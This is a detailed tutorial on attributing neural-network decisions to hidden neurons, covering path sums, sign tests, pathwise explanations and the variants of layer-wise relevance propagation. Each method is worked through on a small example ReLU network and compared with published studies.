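The network now predicts class B, and the probability of A falls from 0.731 to about 0.000002. The sign test marked this neuron as counting against A, but the network does not predict A without it.

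The score for A falls by 9, although h3's contribution was only +3. The rise in g2 accounts for 3 of the 9, and the other 6 comes from g3, which switches on when h3 no longer inhibits it. The path sum gave the right direction but underestimated the effect, because it keeps the gates fixed as they were on the original run.

### When the sign test is still valid

The weights from g1, g2 and g3 to class B are all +1, so they don't reverse any signs on the way to zB. The sign test therefore works for h1, h3 and h4. For example, h3 has two negative outgoing weights and lowers zB, with a path sum of −1. The test still can't determine the effect of h2, whose outgoing weights have different signs.

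The sign test gives the right direction for an active neuron if every later weight on its open paths is non-negative and its own outgoing weights on those paths all have the same sign. Some of the later weights can be negative, as long as every active neuron that the original neuron feeds in the next layer has a non-negative path sum.

Meeting the condition for one logit can still be misleading, because adding the same number to all of a neuron's class weights doesn't change the softmax output. We can add 1 to both of g2's weights and 3 to both of g3's, which makes every weight in the last layer non-negative. Class A's logit is now 2g1, so the condition holds for it, and no path from h3 to that logit has a non-zero product. Yet removing h3 still flips the decision, this time entirely by raising B's logit.

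The difference zA − zB avoids this problem because its weights of 1, −2 and −4 are the same in both versions of the network, and the condition fails for h3 in both. The path sums for the difference are 2, −9, 2 and 1. Multiplying them by the activations gives contributions of +4, −9, +6 and 0 for h1 to h4. By this measure, h3 contributed most towards the network choosing A over B.

A trained classifier is unlikely to meet the condition for many neurons. If the signs of later weights were random, the sign of an outgoing weight would give no information about the sign of a path. Trained weights aren't random, so the test may do better than chance in some networks. But checking whether it does requires the path sums, which make the test unnecessary.

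### The same paths, grouped by input

Grouping the terms by input instead of by neuron gives the network's local linear form. Near the input (1, 2),

zA = 3x1 + x2

zB = 6x1 − x2

These formulas are exact as long as no gate flips, which in this network means x1 < x2 < 3x1. *Switched Linear Projections and Inactive State Sensitivity for Deep Neural Network Interpretability* (Szymanski, McCane and Atkinson, 2019) derives such a formula for any neuron, with a "switched" weight vector and bias that change when the gates do. In the paper's network for MNIST digits, an average of 17% of neurons were active on a given image. Most of the weights therefore lay on no open path for a given image, even though the network classified more than 99% of test images correctly.

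*Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (2020) turns a whole network into a collection of these linear models, one for each combination of gates. The number of possible combinations grows exponentially with the network's size, so the method keeps only those that occur on the training data.

Armenta arranges the local linear form as a table with a row for each class. Each entry is an input multiplied by its slope, and a final column holds the contribution of the biases. In the example, the row for A is 3, 2 and 0, which sums to A's logit of 5, and the row for B is 6, −2 and 0, which sums to B's logit of 4. The table depends only on the function the network computes near the input, so at almost every input, two networks that compute the same function near that input have the same table, even if their hidden activations differ.

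That stability comes with a loss of detail, because the table shows which inputs mattered but not which neurons carried their effect. The 3 in the row for A, for example, is the sum of +8 through h1, −6 through h2 and +1 through h3, but the table contains only the total. Attributing a score to neurons means stopping the sum partway, as the path sums do.

### Explaining a class with some of its paths

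The open paths usually include some that work against the predicted class. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, argue that including these paths makes an explanation give conflicting information, and propose using only the neurons that favour the class. They start from the same expansion, with biases, but use "path" more broadly to mean any connected set of hidden neurons. Such a path can have several neurons in a layer, and its linear model sums all the routes through the set.

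Their algorithm chooses neurons from the top down. In the last hidden layer, it multiplies each neuron's activation by its weight to every class, which gives the neuron's contribution to each logit. It then applies softmax to those contributions, and the value for the target class is the neuron's score. The algorithm keeps the k neurons with the highest scores, if they score above 1 divided by the number of classes, which is the score of a neuron that contributes equally to every class. It repeats the procedure one layer down, counting only contributions that pass through neurons it has already kept. The user sets k, called the width, and the number of layers to cover, called the depth. For any layers below that depth, the explanation uses their full local linear form.

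This score improves on the sign test because it accounts for later weights and for which neurons are active, and because it compares the target class with the others.

Lim and colleagues illustrate the method with a network of three hidden neurons, which we can call a, b and c:

a = ReLU(x2 − x1)

b = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4)

c = ReLU(a − b + 2)

y = c − 1

The network chooses the positive class if y is above zero. On the input (1, 4), the activations are a = 3, b = 1 and c = 4, so y = 3. With a width of 1, the algorithm keeps c, which scores 0.982, and then a, which scores 0.953 against 0.269 for b. (These scores equal exp(v) / (exp(v) + 1) for contributions v of 4, 3 and −1. The printed formula has exp(−v) in place of the 1, which would change the scores but not the choice.)

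The selected path has the linear model x2 − x1, so the explanation is that x2 favoured the positive class and x1 opposed it. With all open paths, the model is −2x1 + 4, which does not depend on x2. Lim and colleagues see the full model as a mixture of two conflicting classifications, since a's path favours the positive class and b's path, taken alone, favours the negative one. The conflict is milder than they suggest, because b's path gives exactly 0 on this input once we add the constant 1 from the later biases, and 0 is the boundary between the classes.

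The selected path gives 3 + 1 = 4 for an output that is actually 3, because it leaves out the −1 from b. It also wrongly suggests that raising x2 would raise the output. Raising x2 from 4 to 5 raises both a and b by 1, so the output stays at 3, as the full model predicts. The selected path is still useful for describing evidence in favour of the class, since setting x2 to zero lowers the output to 1. The full model describes how the score responds to small changes.

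The omission matters more when the aim is to find neurons. With class A of the example network as the target, g1 contributes 6 to A and 3 to B, so it scores 0.953. g2 contributes −1 to A and +1 to B, so it scores 0.119 and the algorithm drops it. In the layer below, h1 scores 0.982 and is kept. But h3 has no connection to g1, so its contribution through the kept neurons is zero and it scores 0.5, which does not exceed the threshold of 0.5. The selected path is h1 and g1, and no setting of the width would add h3. A method that keeps only neurons that support the target at each step can't find a neuron that helps the target by suppressing an opposing neuron, because it has already dropped the opposing neuron.

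To evaluate the method, Lim and colleagues used the selected paths to rank image pixels. In the insertion test, they added pixels to an empty image from most to least important and measured the area under the curve of the network's performance, so higher is better. In the deletion test they removed pixels from the original image in the same order, and lower is better. One of the rival methods, Input × Gradient, multiplies each pixel by its slope, which is the same as using every open path. Comparing it with the new method therefore shows what the selection itself achieves:

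| Network and images | Insertion: all paths | Insertion: selected | Deletion: all paths | Deletion: selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ten ImageNet classes | 0.883 | 0.936 | 0.215 | 0.179 |
| ResNet-18, ten ImageNet classes | 0.689 | 0.805 | 0.180 | 0.179 |
| Five-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 0.742 | 0.833 | 0.142 | 0.239 |

Selecting paths improved the insertion score every time, and the method scored best of the seven compared. Its lead over the best rival was small on VGG-16 (0.936 against 0.928) and larger on the other two networks. Selection also improved the deletion score on VGG-16, but it barely changed it on ResNet-18 and worsened it on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, where the method came fifth of seven. Lim and colleagues suggest that objects fill so much of these images that the pixels left after each removal still influence the decision.

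One would expect roughly this pattern from a method that looks only for support, because insertion measures how well the chosen pixels build up the class from nothing. Neither test intervenes on a neuron, so the results don't establish that the selected neurons mattered more than the ones left out.

The selected paths can still help explain mistakes. VGG-16 classified one photograph of a mantis as a prison, and the path for "prison" highlighted a background that resembles bars. In an image of a fox, separate paths from two neurons in the last hidden layer highlighted the eyes and the ears.

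### Large weights and important neurons

Another shortcut is to ignore signs and assume that neurons with large weights matter most. This fails for inactive neurons such as g3. A more basic problem is that the size of a weight is partly arbitrary.

If we multiply h3's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, its activation on the example input rises from 3 to 30 and its outgoing weights change from −1 to −0.1. The network still gives the same output on every input, because the product of the weights along each path through h3 stays the same. The contribution to zA is also unchanged, at 30 · 0.1 = 3. This works for any hidden ReLU neuron and any positive factor, as long as we scale the neuron's bias along with its incoming weights.

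Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) examined the consequences for pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller, in *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations*. After they randomly rescaled a trained network in this way, pruning the smallest weights removed a different set and led to large drops in accuracy. They instead score a weight by adding the absolute products of all the paths through it, a sum that rescaling doesn't change. The score doesn't show the direction of a weight's effect, and it counts closed paths as well as open ones, so it measures how much a weight could matter across inputs.

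On a ResNet-18 without rescaling, however, the two methods gave the same accuracy after retraining, whether they removed 10% or 80% of the weights. Ordinary training seems to make weight sizes somewhat meaningful, even though the network's function doesn't require them to be.

In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how well a weight's size predicts its effect on accuracy. They trained three image classifiers, LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and the 100-class Mini-ImageNet. They ranked the weights by absolute size, then set weights to zero one at a time and ranked them again by the loss of accuracy. At most about 25% of the weights in the top tenth by size were also in the top tenth by effect on accuracy. Two unrelated rankings would share about 10%, so size and effect are only weakly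 related. The overlap was higher, at 42%, for a LeNet trained on charts of futures prices.

Changing many large weights together had a much stronger effect. Adding a fixed amount to the largest tenth of ResNet-18's weights lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 45 percentage points, compared with 15 points for the next tenth and 6 for a random tenth. Multiplying the weights by a constant produced a bigger gap, 74 points against 5, but this comparison is less fair because multiplication changes large weights more.

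Chen, Yin and colleagues also set a tenth of the weights to zero, kept them there and retrained the rest for 20 epochs. On CIFAR-10, both ResNets recovered from losing any tenth except the one containing the largest weights. Without those, accuracy stayed near the 10% expected from guessing. Most of that damage came from a narrow band around the top 0.1% of weights. They acknowledge that the network may also fail to recover because it has lost too much capacity.

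The 25% figure probably understates the relationship in large networks. The CIFAR-10 test set had 6,000 images, so accuracy could only change in steps of one image, and ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights. Removing a single weight will often change no classifications, so huge numbers of weights are tied and their order is arbitrary. Chen, Yin and colleagues consider the overlap most reliable for LeNet for a similar reason. They report no estimates of variance.

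The study's title is also misleading for anyone interested in neurons as defined here, because its "neurons" are single weights. Setting one weight to zero cuts one connection, whereas removing a neuron cuts all its outgoing connections. A neuron with many small weights could be essential to a classification even if removing any one of them would barely affect the network.

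## Passing relevance backward, layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts at the logit and works backward one layer at a time, so it doesn't need a list of paths. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method to measure how much each pixel of an image counted for or against a class. The calculation also gives every hidden neuron a relevance score before it reaches the pixels, so someone who wants to rank neurons can stop at the layer they are interested in.

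### The basic rule

Suppose neuron k has relevance R_k. Under the basic rule, which later work calls LRP-0, k passes a message to each neuron j in the layer below:

R_{j←k} = (a_j w_jk / z_k) · R_k

The fraction is the part of k's pre-activation that came from j. The relevance of j is the sum of the messages that arrive from the layer above:

R_j = Σ_k R_{j←k}

At the output, the chosen logit's relevance is its own value, and every other logit has a relevance of zero.

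In a network without biases, the proof of conservation takes two lines:

Σ_j R_{j←k} = R_k · (Σ_j a_j w_jk) / z_k = R_k

Σ_j R_j = Σ_j Σ_k R_{j←k} = Σ_k Σ_j R_{j←k} = Σ_k R_k

The first line shows that each neuron passes on exactly the relevance it has. The second adds up the same messages in a different order, so two neighbouring layers have the same total relevance. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on, because every message to it contains its activation as a factor. We can therefore set the messages it sends to zero when z_k = 0, which avoids dividing by zero.

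Conservation alone doesn't make the shares meaningful. Bach and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier whose score they divide in proportion to the absolute size of each term. For class A in the example network, that rule would divide the 5 between g1 and g2 in the ratio 6 to 1, giving 4.29 and 0.71. The total is right, but g2 now seems to support A. Bach and colleagues therefore define LRP by a set of constraints that many rules can satisfy. According to *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Neural Networks with Local Renormalization Layers* (Binder, Montavon and colleagues, 2016), each message in the original rules is a fraction of R_k, and the fractions for each k sum to 1. The rules differ in how they choose the fractions, especially for negative contributions.

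### The example, message by message

The backward pass for class A starts with zA = 5. The three neurons of the last hidden layer contributed 6, −1 and 0 to that sum, so their messages are

g1: 6/5 · 5 = +6

g2: −1/5 · 5 = −1

g3: 0/5 · 5 = 0

The pre-activation of g1 is 3, made up of 4 from h1, −1 from h2 and 0 from h4. Its relevance of 6 therefore splits into

h1: 4/3 · 6 = +8

h2: −1/3 · 6 = −2

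h4: 0/3 · 6 = 0

The pre-activation of g2 is 1, made up of 4 from h2 and −3 from h3, and its relevance is −1:

h2: 4/1 · (−1) = −4

h3: −3/1 · (−1) = +3

Since g3 has no relevance, its messages to h1 and h3 are zero. The table collects all the messages between the two hidden layers.

| To | From g1 | From g2 | From g3 | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | +8 | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| h2 | −2 | −4 | 0 | −6 |
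| h3 | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| h4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | +6 | −1 | 0 | 5 |

The sign test went wrong on the +3 for h3. The weight from h3 to g2 is negative, so h3's fraction of g2 is −3. But g2's relevance is also negative, so the product is positive. In general, a message has the opposite sign to R_k whenever j's contribution to z_k has the opposite sign to z_k.

The fractions can be negative or greater than 1. The relevance of g2 is only −1, but its messages are −4 and +3, because its small pre-activation is the sum of two larger contributions that nearly cancel. A neuron can therefore have a large relevance even if every neuron it feeds into has a small one.

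The last step passes relevance to the inputs. Input x1 receives 8 from h1, −6 from h2 and 1 from h3, for a total of 3, and x2 receives 2 from h3. These totals match the terms of the local linear form, 3x1 + x2.

To explain why the network chose A over B, we start from zA − zB = 1 and use the weights 1, −2 and −4. The relevances of g1, g2 and g3 are then 3, −2 and 0, and the layer below gets

h1: 4/3 · 3 = +4

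h2: −1/3 · 3 + 4/1 · (−2) = −1 − 8 = −9

h3: −3/1 · (−2) = +6

h4: 0

The total is 1, as it should be. Running the pass separately for zB gives 4, 3, −3 and 0, and subtracting these from the shares for zA gives the same answer. The results match because LRP-0's messages are proportional to the relevance being divided.

### The same numbers from an ordinary gradient

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives each hidden neuron its activation times the slope of the logit with respect to that activation:

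R_j = a_j · ∂z_c/∂a_j

The proof works down from the output. In the last hidden layer R_j = a_j w_jc, and w_jc is the slope. Now suppose the formula holds for the neurons k of some layer. Write each activation as a_k = G_k z_k, where G_k is the gate. For the layer below,

R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / z_k) · G_k z_k · ∂z_c/∂a_k

= a_j Σ_k w_jk G_k · ∂z_c/∂a_k

= a_j · ∂z_c/∂a_j

The pre-activation cancels. The last line is the chain rule, because w_jk G_k is the slope of a_k with respect to a_j. The formula therefore holds for every layer.

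Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training, finds all these slopes in one backward pass. Each neuron's slope is its path sum, so the pass covers every open path. The slopes for h1 to h4 are 4, −6, 1 and 2, and multiplying them by the activations gives 8, −6, 3 and 0 again.

A change of variable shows why the division in LRP-0 disappears. Let c_k = R_k / a_k be the relevance per unit of activation for an active neuron. In these terms the rule becomes

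c_j = Σ_k w_jk · (a_k / z_k) · c_k

Backpropagation has the same form, with the slope of the activation function in place of the ratio a_k / z_k. For ReLU, both are 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when its pre-activation is negative. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, proved more generally that LRP is a backward pass that uses f(z)/z wherever backpropagation uses f′(z). They credit Shrikumar's and Kindermans's groups with proving the ReLU case in 2016.

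This makes LRP-0 less distinctive than it first appeared. Bach and colleagues had distinguished LRP from methods based on partial derivatives, partly because it doesn't require the activation function to be differentiable. That is true of LRP in general, but in a ReLU network LRP-0 only multiplies the gradient by the activation.

The multiplication matters, though, because it turns a sensitivity into a share of the output. Ancona and colleagues give the example of two investments whose value in ten years will be 1.05x1 + 10x2. The slope is larger for x2, so the next dollar should go there. But if someone invests $100,000 in x1 and $1,000 in x2, x1 supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000.

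### Where the equality ends, and what it implies

The equality depends on the activation function. For tanh, which levels off for large inputs, LRP-0 uses the average slope between 0 and z, f(z)/z, while the gradient is the slope at z. At z = 2 these are about 0.48 and 0.07, so LRP-0 gives a saturated tanh neuron much more relevance than activation times gradient does.

Sigmoid and softplus cause a worse problem because they are not zero at z = 0. For a sigmoid neuron with z = 0.01, f(z)/z is about 50, although the slope is only 0.25. When Ancona and colleagues tried LRP on MNIST networks with these functions, the attributions concentrated on a few pixels and were not meaningful.

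Their proof concerns LRP-ε, a version of the rule that adds a small number ε to the denominator's magnitude. Bach and colleagues introduced ε because the fractions can become arbitrarily large when z_k is near zero. For LRP-0 in a ReLU network, this is mostly a numerical precision problem, since R_k shrinks along with z_k and the messages stay finite. A larger ε absorbs some of the relevance, which changes the shares and breaks the equality. The equality also fails for rules that treat positive and negative contributions differently.

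Where the equality does hold, LRP-0 has the same weaknesses as the gradient. One is that relevance can jump when a gate flips. On the input (1, 2.99), g2 is barely on, with an activation of 0.01, and the relevances of h2 and h3 for class A are −6 and +3.99. On the input (1, 3.01), g2 is off, and those relevances are −2 and 0, although zA changes only from 5.99 to 6.

In deep networks, many gates can flip between similar inputs. Samek, Arras and colleagues say in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* that this kind of instability makes LRP-0 explanations noisy. They recommend the rule only for simple functions, such as the top few layers of an image classifier. Ancona and colleagues similarly found, by comparing attributions with the effect of removing pixels, that all the gradient-based methods they tested on Inception-v3 were poor at predicting whether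 a pixel raised or lowered the score.

The gradient also leaves out interactions between variables. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) classifies LRP-ε with ReLU as a method that gives each variable only its own first-order term in a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point. This omission is one reason LRP-0's shares can differ from the effects of removing neurons.

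### Biases

The example network has no biases, which makes conservation exact among its neurons. Suppose we give g1 a bias of +1. Its activation rises from 3 to 4, and zA rises to 2·4 − 1 = 7. The relevance of g1 is now 8, and it splits into

h1: 4/4 · 8 = +8

h2: −1/4 · 8 = −2

bias: 1/4 · 8 = +2

The messages from g2 haven't changed, so h1, h2 and h3 still have relevances of 8, −6 and 3. These sum to 5, and the bias receives the other 2. In the general formula from Bach and colleagues, the neurons below k together receive R_k · (1 − b_k/z_k), and the bias receives the rest. A negative bias can make the neurons' total larger than R_k. Samek and colleagues call conservation approximate for this reason, although it is exact once we count the bias's share.

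Bach and colleagues also allow the bias's share to be redistributed among the neurons. An equal split of the 2 would give h1, h2 and h4 an extra 0.67 each, so h4 would have positive relevance despite being inactive. We could instead divide the relevance of g1 in proportion to the neurons' contributions alone, by leaving the bias out of the denominator:

h1: 4/3 · 8 = +10.67

h2: −1/3 · 8 − 4 = −6.67

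h3: +3

h4: 0

These sum to 7, and the ranking is the same as before. But proportional redistribution can give very misleading results when the bias is large. Suppose a neuron gets +0.02 and −0.01 from its two inputs and has a bias of 10. If its relevance is 10.01, the two inputs receive 20.02 and −10.01, even though neither had much effect on the neuron.

The signs can also reverse. If the inputs contribute +1 and −2 and the bias is +3, the neuron is active with a pre-activation of 2. The inputs sum to −1, and dividing by that sum gives a fraction of −1 to the input that helped activate the neuron and +2 to the input that opposed it.

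Keeping the bias's share separate seems better for identifying which neurons mattered. It preserves the equality with activation times gradient, and it shows when most of a score comes from constants in the network, which redistribution would hide. Redistribution does give a complete list of neuron shares, which is easier to present and lets a reader compare shares as percentages of the score.

The bias's share still depends on the input. In the example, the bias contributes 2 only while g1 is on. For layers further from the output, the total has to include the biases of all the layers above.

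### The procedure and its cost

Montavon (2016), in *Tutorial*, breaks the calculation for each layer into four short steps, which are steps 3 to 6 here:

1. Run the network forward on the input and store the activations.
2. Set the relevance of the chosen output to its value and the relevance of the other outputs to zero.
3. For each neuron k in the upper layer, compute the pre-activation z_k, including the bias.
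4. Divide: s_k = R_k / z_k, or zero if z_k is zero.
5. Pass the results back through the weights: c_j = Σ_k w_jk s_k.
6. Multiply by the activations: R_j = a_j c_j. Record b_k s_k as the share of each bias.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 down to the layer of interest, then check that the neurons' relevances and all the recorded bias shares add up to the chosen output.

Montavon's code leaves out the recording of bias shares, so its totals can shrink or grow from layer to layer without any visible explanation.

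For the step from g1, g2 and g3 to h1 to h4, the intermediate values are

z = (3, 1, −1)

s = (2, −1, 0)

c = (4, −6, 1, 2)

R = (8, −6, 3, 0)

The values in c are the slopes from the gradient, as the proof requires.

The backward pass uses each weight about once, so it takes roughly as much computation as a forward pass. Montavon's first example is a digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons. Removing these 400 neurons one at a time to measure each one's effect would take 400 extra forward passes, whereas LRP scores all of them in one backward pass. Samek and colleagues report that a graphics processor can compute hundreds of LRP explanations per second.

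### Convolution, pooling, normalisation and skip connections

Most image classifiers have layers that don't look like the ones in the example, but many of these layers still compute weighted sums. A convolutional layer is made up of filters, and each neuron computes a weighted sum over a small patch of the layer below, so LRP-0 applies unchanged. Montavon uses the software's own functions to avoid writing out the full table of weights. Step 3 is an ordinary forward call to the layer, and step 5 is the gradient of Σ_k z_k s_k with the s_k held constant. Since relevances within a layer are additive, summing a filter's relevances over all positions gives the relevance of the whole filter.

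Max pooling shrinks a layer by keeping only the largest activation in each patch. Suppose a patch contains 3, 2.9, 0 and 0, and the pooled output has a relevance of 6. Samek and colleagues describe a winner-take-all scheme, which gives all 6 to the neuron with activation 3. The gradient also passes only through that neuron. Montavon treats the layer as average pooling during the backward pass, which gives 3.05 to the first neuron and 2.95 to the second.

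Bach and colleagues connect the two approaches by treating the maximum as the limit of a series of generalised means. If the shares are proportional to the activations raised to a power p, they match the average-pooling shares at p = 1 and approach winner-take-all as p grows. Winner-take-all follows the signal the network passed forward. But removing the winner would only lower the pooled output from 3 to 2.9, so ranking neurons by their winner-take-all shares can make the winner look much more important than its near-equal neighbour.

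Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's pre-activation using statistics from the training data. Once training is over these statistics are constants, so the layer computes

u_k (z_k − μ_k) / σ_k + v_k

where μ_k and σ_k are the stored mean and standard deviation, and u_k and v_k are learned. Samek and colleagues recommend merging this into the neighbouring layer before running LRP. The merged weights are w_jk u_k / σ_k, and the merged bias is u_k (b_k − μ_k) / σ_k + v_k. The network's outputs stay the same, but a layer that had no bias may now have a large one, which is another reason to keep track of bias shares.

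Some older image classifiers use local renormalisation, which divides a neuron's activation by a quantity that grows with the activity of its neighbours. LRP-0 doesn't cover this step because it isn't a weighted sum. Binder and colleagues compared two ways to handle it. One ignores the normalisation and passes all the relevance to the neuron itself. The other uses a Taylor expansion, which also gives some relevance, often with the opposite sign, to the neighbours that suppressed the neuron.

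They then replaced pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant, and measured the area under the curve of the falling class score, where a smaller area is better. On CIFAR-10 with LRP-ε, the area was 37.10 when they ignored the normalisation and 35.47 when they used the Taylor expansion. On two larger collections of photographs, the expansion clearly helped for small values of ε, but with other settings it made little difference or was slightly worse.

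A skip connection carries an activation past one or more layers and adds it to a later result. This addition is a weighted sum in which both weights are 1, so LRP-0 divides the relevance in proportion to the two terms. If the skipped layers produce −1 and the skip connection carries 4, the sum is 3. A relevance of 6 then splits into −2 for the skipped layers and 8 for the skip connection. The relevances of the neurons in a skipped layer won't add up to the output, because some of the relevance passes through the skip connection instead. To restore the total, we can treat the skip connection as a set of extra neurons that copy the activation through each layer.

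### Software

Any framework that computes gradients can compute LRP-0 for a ReLU network. A hidden layer's relevance scores are the gradient of the chosen logit with respect to that layer, multiplied by the layer's activations. Ancona and colleagues show that the same method works for other activation functions if the gradient of the activation function is replaced with the function's output divided by its input.

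Dedicated libraries are more useful for applying different rules to different layers. Zennit and Captum both implement LRP for PyTorch networks. LXT is designed for transformers, which multiply activations together and so need rules beyond LRP-0. A library's default settings can change the results, particularly its choice of rule and how it treats biases and max pooling. The example network can be used as a quick test. With LRP-0 and zA as the output, a library should return 8, −6, 3 and 0 for h1 to h4. Adding the bias of +1 to g1 should leave these values unchanged if the library keeps bias shares separate.

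### Relevance along walks

The relevance of h2, −6, combines everything that passes through h2, so it doesn't show that −2 went through g1 and −4 through g2. The message table shows this split. *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (Xiong, Schnake and colleagues, 2026) generalises this breakdown to any set of neurons in any number of layers.

Their basic unit is a walk, which consists of one neuron from each layer, including an input and an output. The relevance of a walk is the output's relevance multiplied by the fraction at each step down. For the walk from class A through g2 and h3 to x2,

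5 · (−1/5) · (−3/1) · (2/3) = +2

This equals the term for the same path in the path expansion. With LRP-0 and no biases, the two are always equal, because each pre-activation cancels as it did in the gradient proof. Other rules use different fractions, so their walks have different relevances. Xiong and colleagues also divide each walk's relevance by the total, so that the relevances sum to 1. In the example the total is 5, so the walk above has a normalised relevance of 0.4.

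They define three quantities by analogy with probability:

- The joint relevance of several neurons is the sum over all walks that pass through every one of them. For h2 and g2 it is −4/5 = −0.8.
- The marginal relevance of one neuron is the sum over all walks through it. For h2 it is −6/5 = −1.2, which is its ordinary LRP relevance divided by the total.
- The conditional relevance of one neuron given another is their joint relevance divided by the marginal relevance of the other. If the denominator is zero, the definition sets it to zero.

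Conditional relevance can be read in either direction. Given h2, the conditional relevance of g2 is −0.8 / −1.2 = 2/3, so two thirds of h2's evidence against class A passes through g2. Given h3, the conditional relevance of g2 is 1, so h3 supports class A entirely by suppressing g2. Given g2, the conditional relevances of h2 and h3 are 4 and −3, the same fractions that LRP-0 used to divide g2's relevance. The analogy with probability is limited because these values can be negative or greater than 1.

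We compute a joint relevance by running the usual backward pass, but at each layer that contains chosen neurons, we set the relevance of all the other neurons to zero before continuing. For example, if we keep only g2 in the last hidden layer, the pass gives −4 to h2 and +3 to h3. This takes one backward pass for each combination of neurons, and Xiong and colleagues prove that it gives the same answer as adding up the relevances of the walks.

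Normalisation puts the relevances of different layers on the same scale, but they still can't be added across layers. Adding the 6 for g1 to the 8 for h1 would count walks through both neurons twice. When a total over several layers is useful, Xiong and colleagues propose dividing each walk's relevance equally among its members. Walks in the example have four members, so h1 would get a quarter of 8, and the shares of all neurons, inputs and outputs would sum to 5.

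The definition also requires the total output relevance to be positive, because dividing by a negative total would reverse every sign. A similar condition applies to the contributions to each neuron. In the example, g3 violates this condition, but that has no effect because g3 has no relevance to divide. The fractions in the paper's definition add up to 1 over the neurons alone, without the bias. This amounts to redistributing the bias's share in proportion, which has the problems described above. Treating each bias as an extra neuron avoids these problems.

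Xiong and colleagues tested joint relevance against interventions. For sets of neurons in two layers, they define the joint contribution as

f − f(first set removed) − f(second set removed) + f(both removed)

where f is the chosen output. On a small fully connected network trained on MNIST, the correlation between joint relevance and joint contribution was 0.947 for two layers and 0.447 for three. Simply adding the ordinary LRP relevances of the sets gave 0.457 and 0.010. The simpler method was never meant to measure interactions, so the comparison is rather easy to win, and the drop from two layers to three suggests that joint relevance becomes less reliable as combinations get longer.

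In the example network, two neurons' joint contribution to zA can differ from their joint relevance. For h3 and g2, the joint contribution is 5 − (−4) − 6 + 0 = 3, the same as their joint relevance before normalisation. For h3 and g3, it is 5 − (−4) − 5 + 2 = 6, but their joint relevance is zero because g3 is off on the original run. This 6 is the part of h3's removal effect that its path sum leaves out.

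## Choosing how to treat negative contributions

LRP-0 turned g2's relevance of −1 into −4 for h2 and +3 for h3 because g2's inputs of +4 and −3 nearly cancel. With inputs of +100 and −99, the pre-activation would still be 1, but the messages would be −100 and +99. In a deep network with many such near-cancellations, the relevances in lower layers can become large, opposite in sign and very sensitive to small changes in the input.

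Several other LRP rules reduce the problem by shrinking unstable messages or giving negative contributions less weight, but they can also remove real evidence. In the example network, h3 acts only through negative weights, yet removing it flips the prediction.

### The ε, γ, αβ and z+ rules

These rules differ only in the fraction of R_k that neuron k passes to neuron j. For each weight w, let w⁺ = max(0, w) and w⁻ = min(0, w).

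The ε rule makes the denominator larger, which limits the messages from neurons whose pre-activations are close to zero:

R_{j←k} = a_j w_jk / (z_k + ε · sign(z_k)) · R_k

The γ rule gives extra weight to positive contributions, so negative ones cancel less of the total:

R_{j←k} = a_j (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk) / Σ_i a_i (w_ik + γ w⁺_ik) · R_k

The αβ rule divides the positive and negative contributions separately, and α and β set how much relevance each group gets:

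R_{j←k} = [α · a_j w⁺_jk / Σ_i a_i w⁺_ik − β · a_j w⁻_jk / Σ_i a_i w⁻_ik] · R_k

The condition α − β = 1 keeps the total equal to R_k. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives the z+ rule, which ignores negative contributions:

R_{j←k} = a_j w⁺_jk / Σ_i a_i w⁺_ik · R_k

As an example, here is the full calculation for class A with γ = 1. Doubling the positive weights turns the contributions to zA into 12 from g1 and −1 from g2, which sum to 11:

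g1: 12/11 · 5 = +5.455

g2: −1/11 · 5 = −0.455

The inputs to g1 become 8 from h1 and −1 from h2, which sum to 7:

h1: 8/7 · 5.455 = +6.23

h2: −1/7 · 5.455 = −0.78

The inputs to g2 become 8 from h2 and −3 from h3, which sum to 5:

h2: 8/5 · (−0.455) = −0.73

h3: −3/5 · (−0.455) = +0.27

The two messages to h2 add up to −1.51. The table gives the results for every rule, and h4 is zero throughout.

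| Rule | h1 | h2 | h3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 8 | −6 | 3 | 5 |
| ε = 1 | 5 | −2.92 | 1.25 | 3.33 |
| γ = 1 | 6.23 | −1.51 | 0.27 | 5 |
| α = 2, β = 1 | 20 | −20 | 5 | 5 |
| z+ | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The ε rule halves the messages from g2, whose pre-activation is only 1, but reduces those from g1 by a quarter. It absorbs a third of the score in the process. (An ε of 1 is far too large for practical use in a network with values this small.)

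With γ = 1, the fractions of g2's relevance change from 4 and −3 to 1.6 and −0.6. They approach 1 and 0 as γ grows, so the γ rule covers the range between LRP-0 and z+.

The αβ rule can exaggerate negative contributions. g1 contributed 6 to zA and g2 contributed only −1, but with α = 2 and β = 1 the rule assigns them relevances of 10 and −5. With these settings, the total negative relevance is always half the size of the total positive relevance, however small the negative contributions are. Applying the rule again at the next layer gives h1 and h2 relevances of equal size.

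Conservation also fails if a neuron has no negative contributions, because no input receives the β share. All the weights to class B are positive, so with α = 2 and β = 1 the shares of zB sum to 8 instead of 4.

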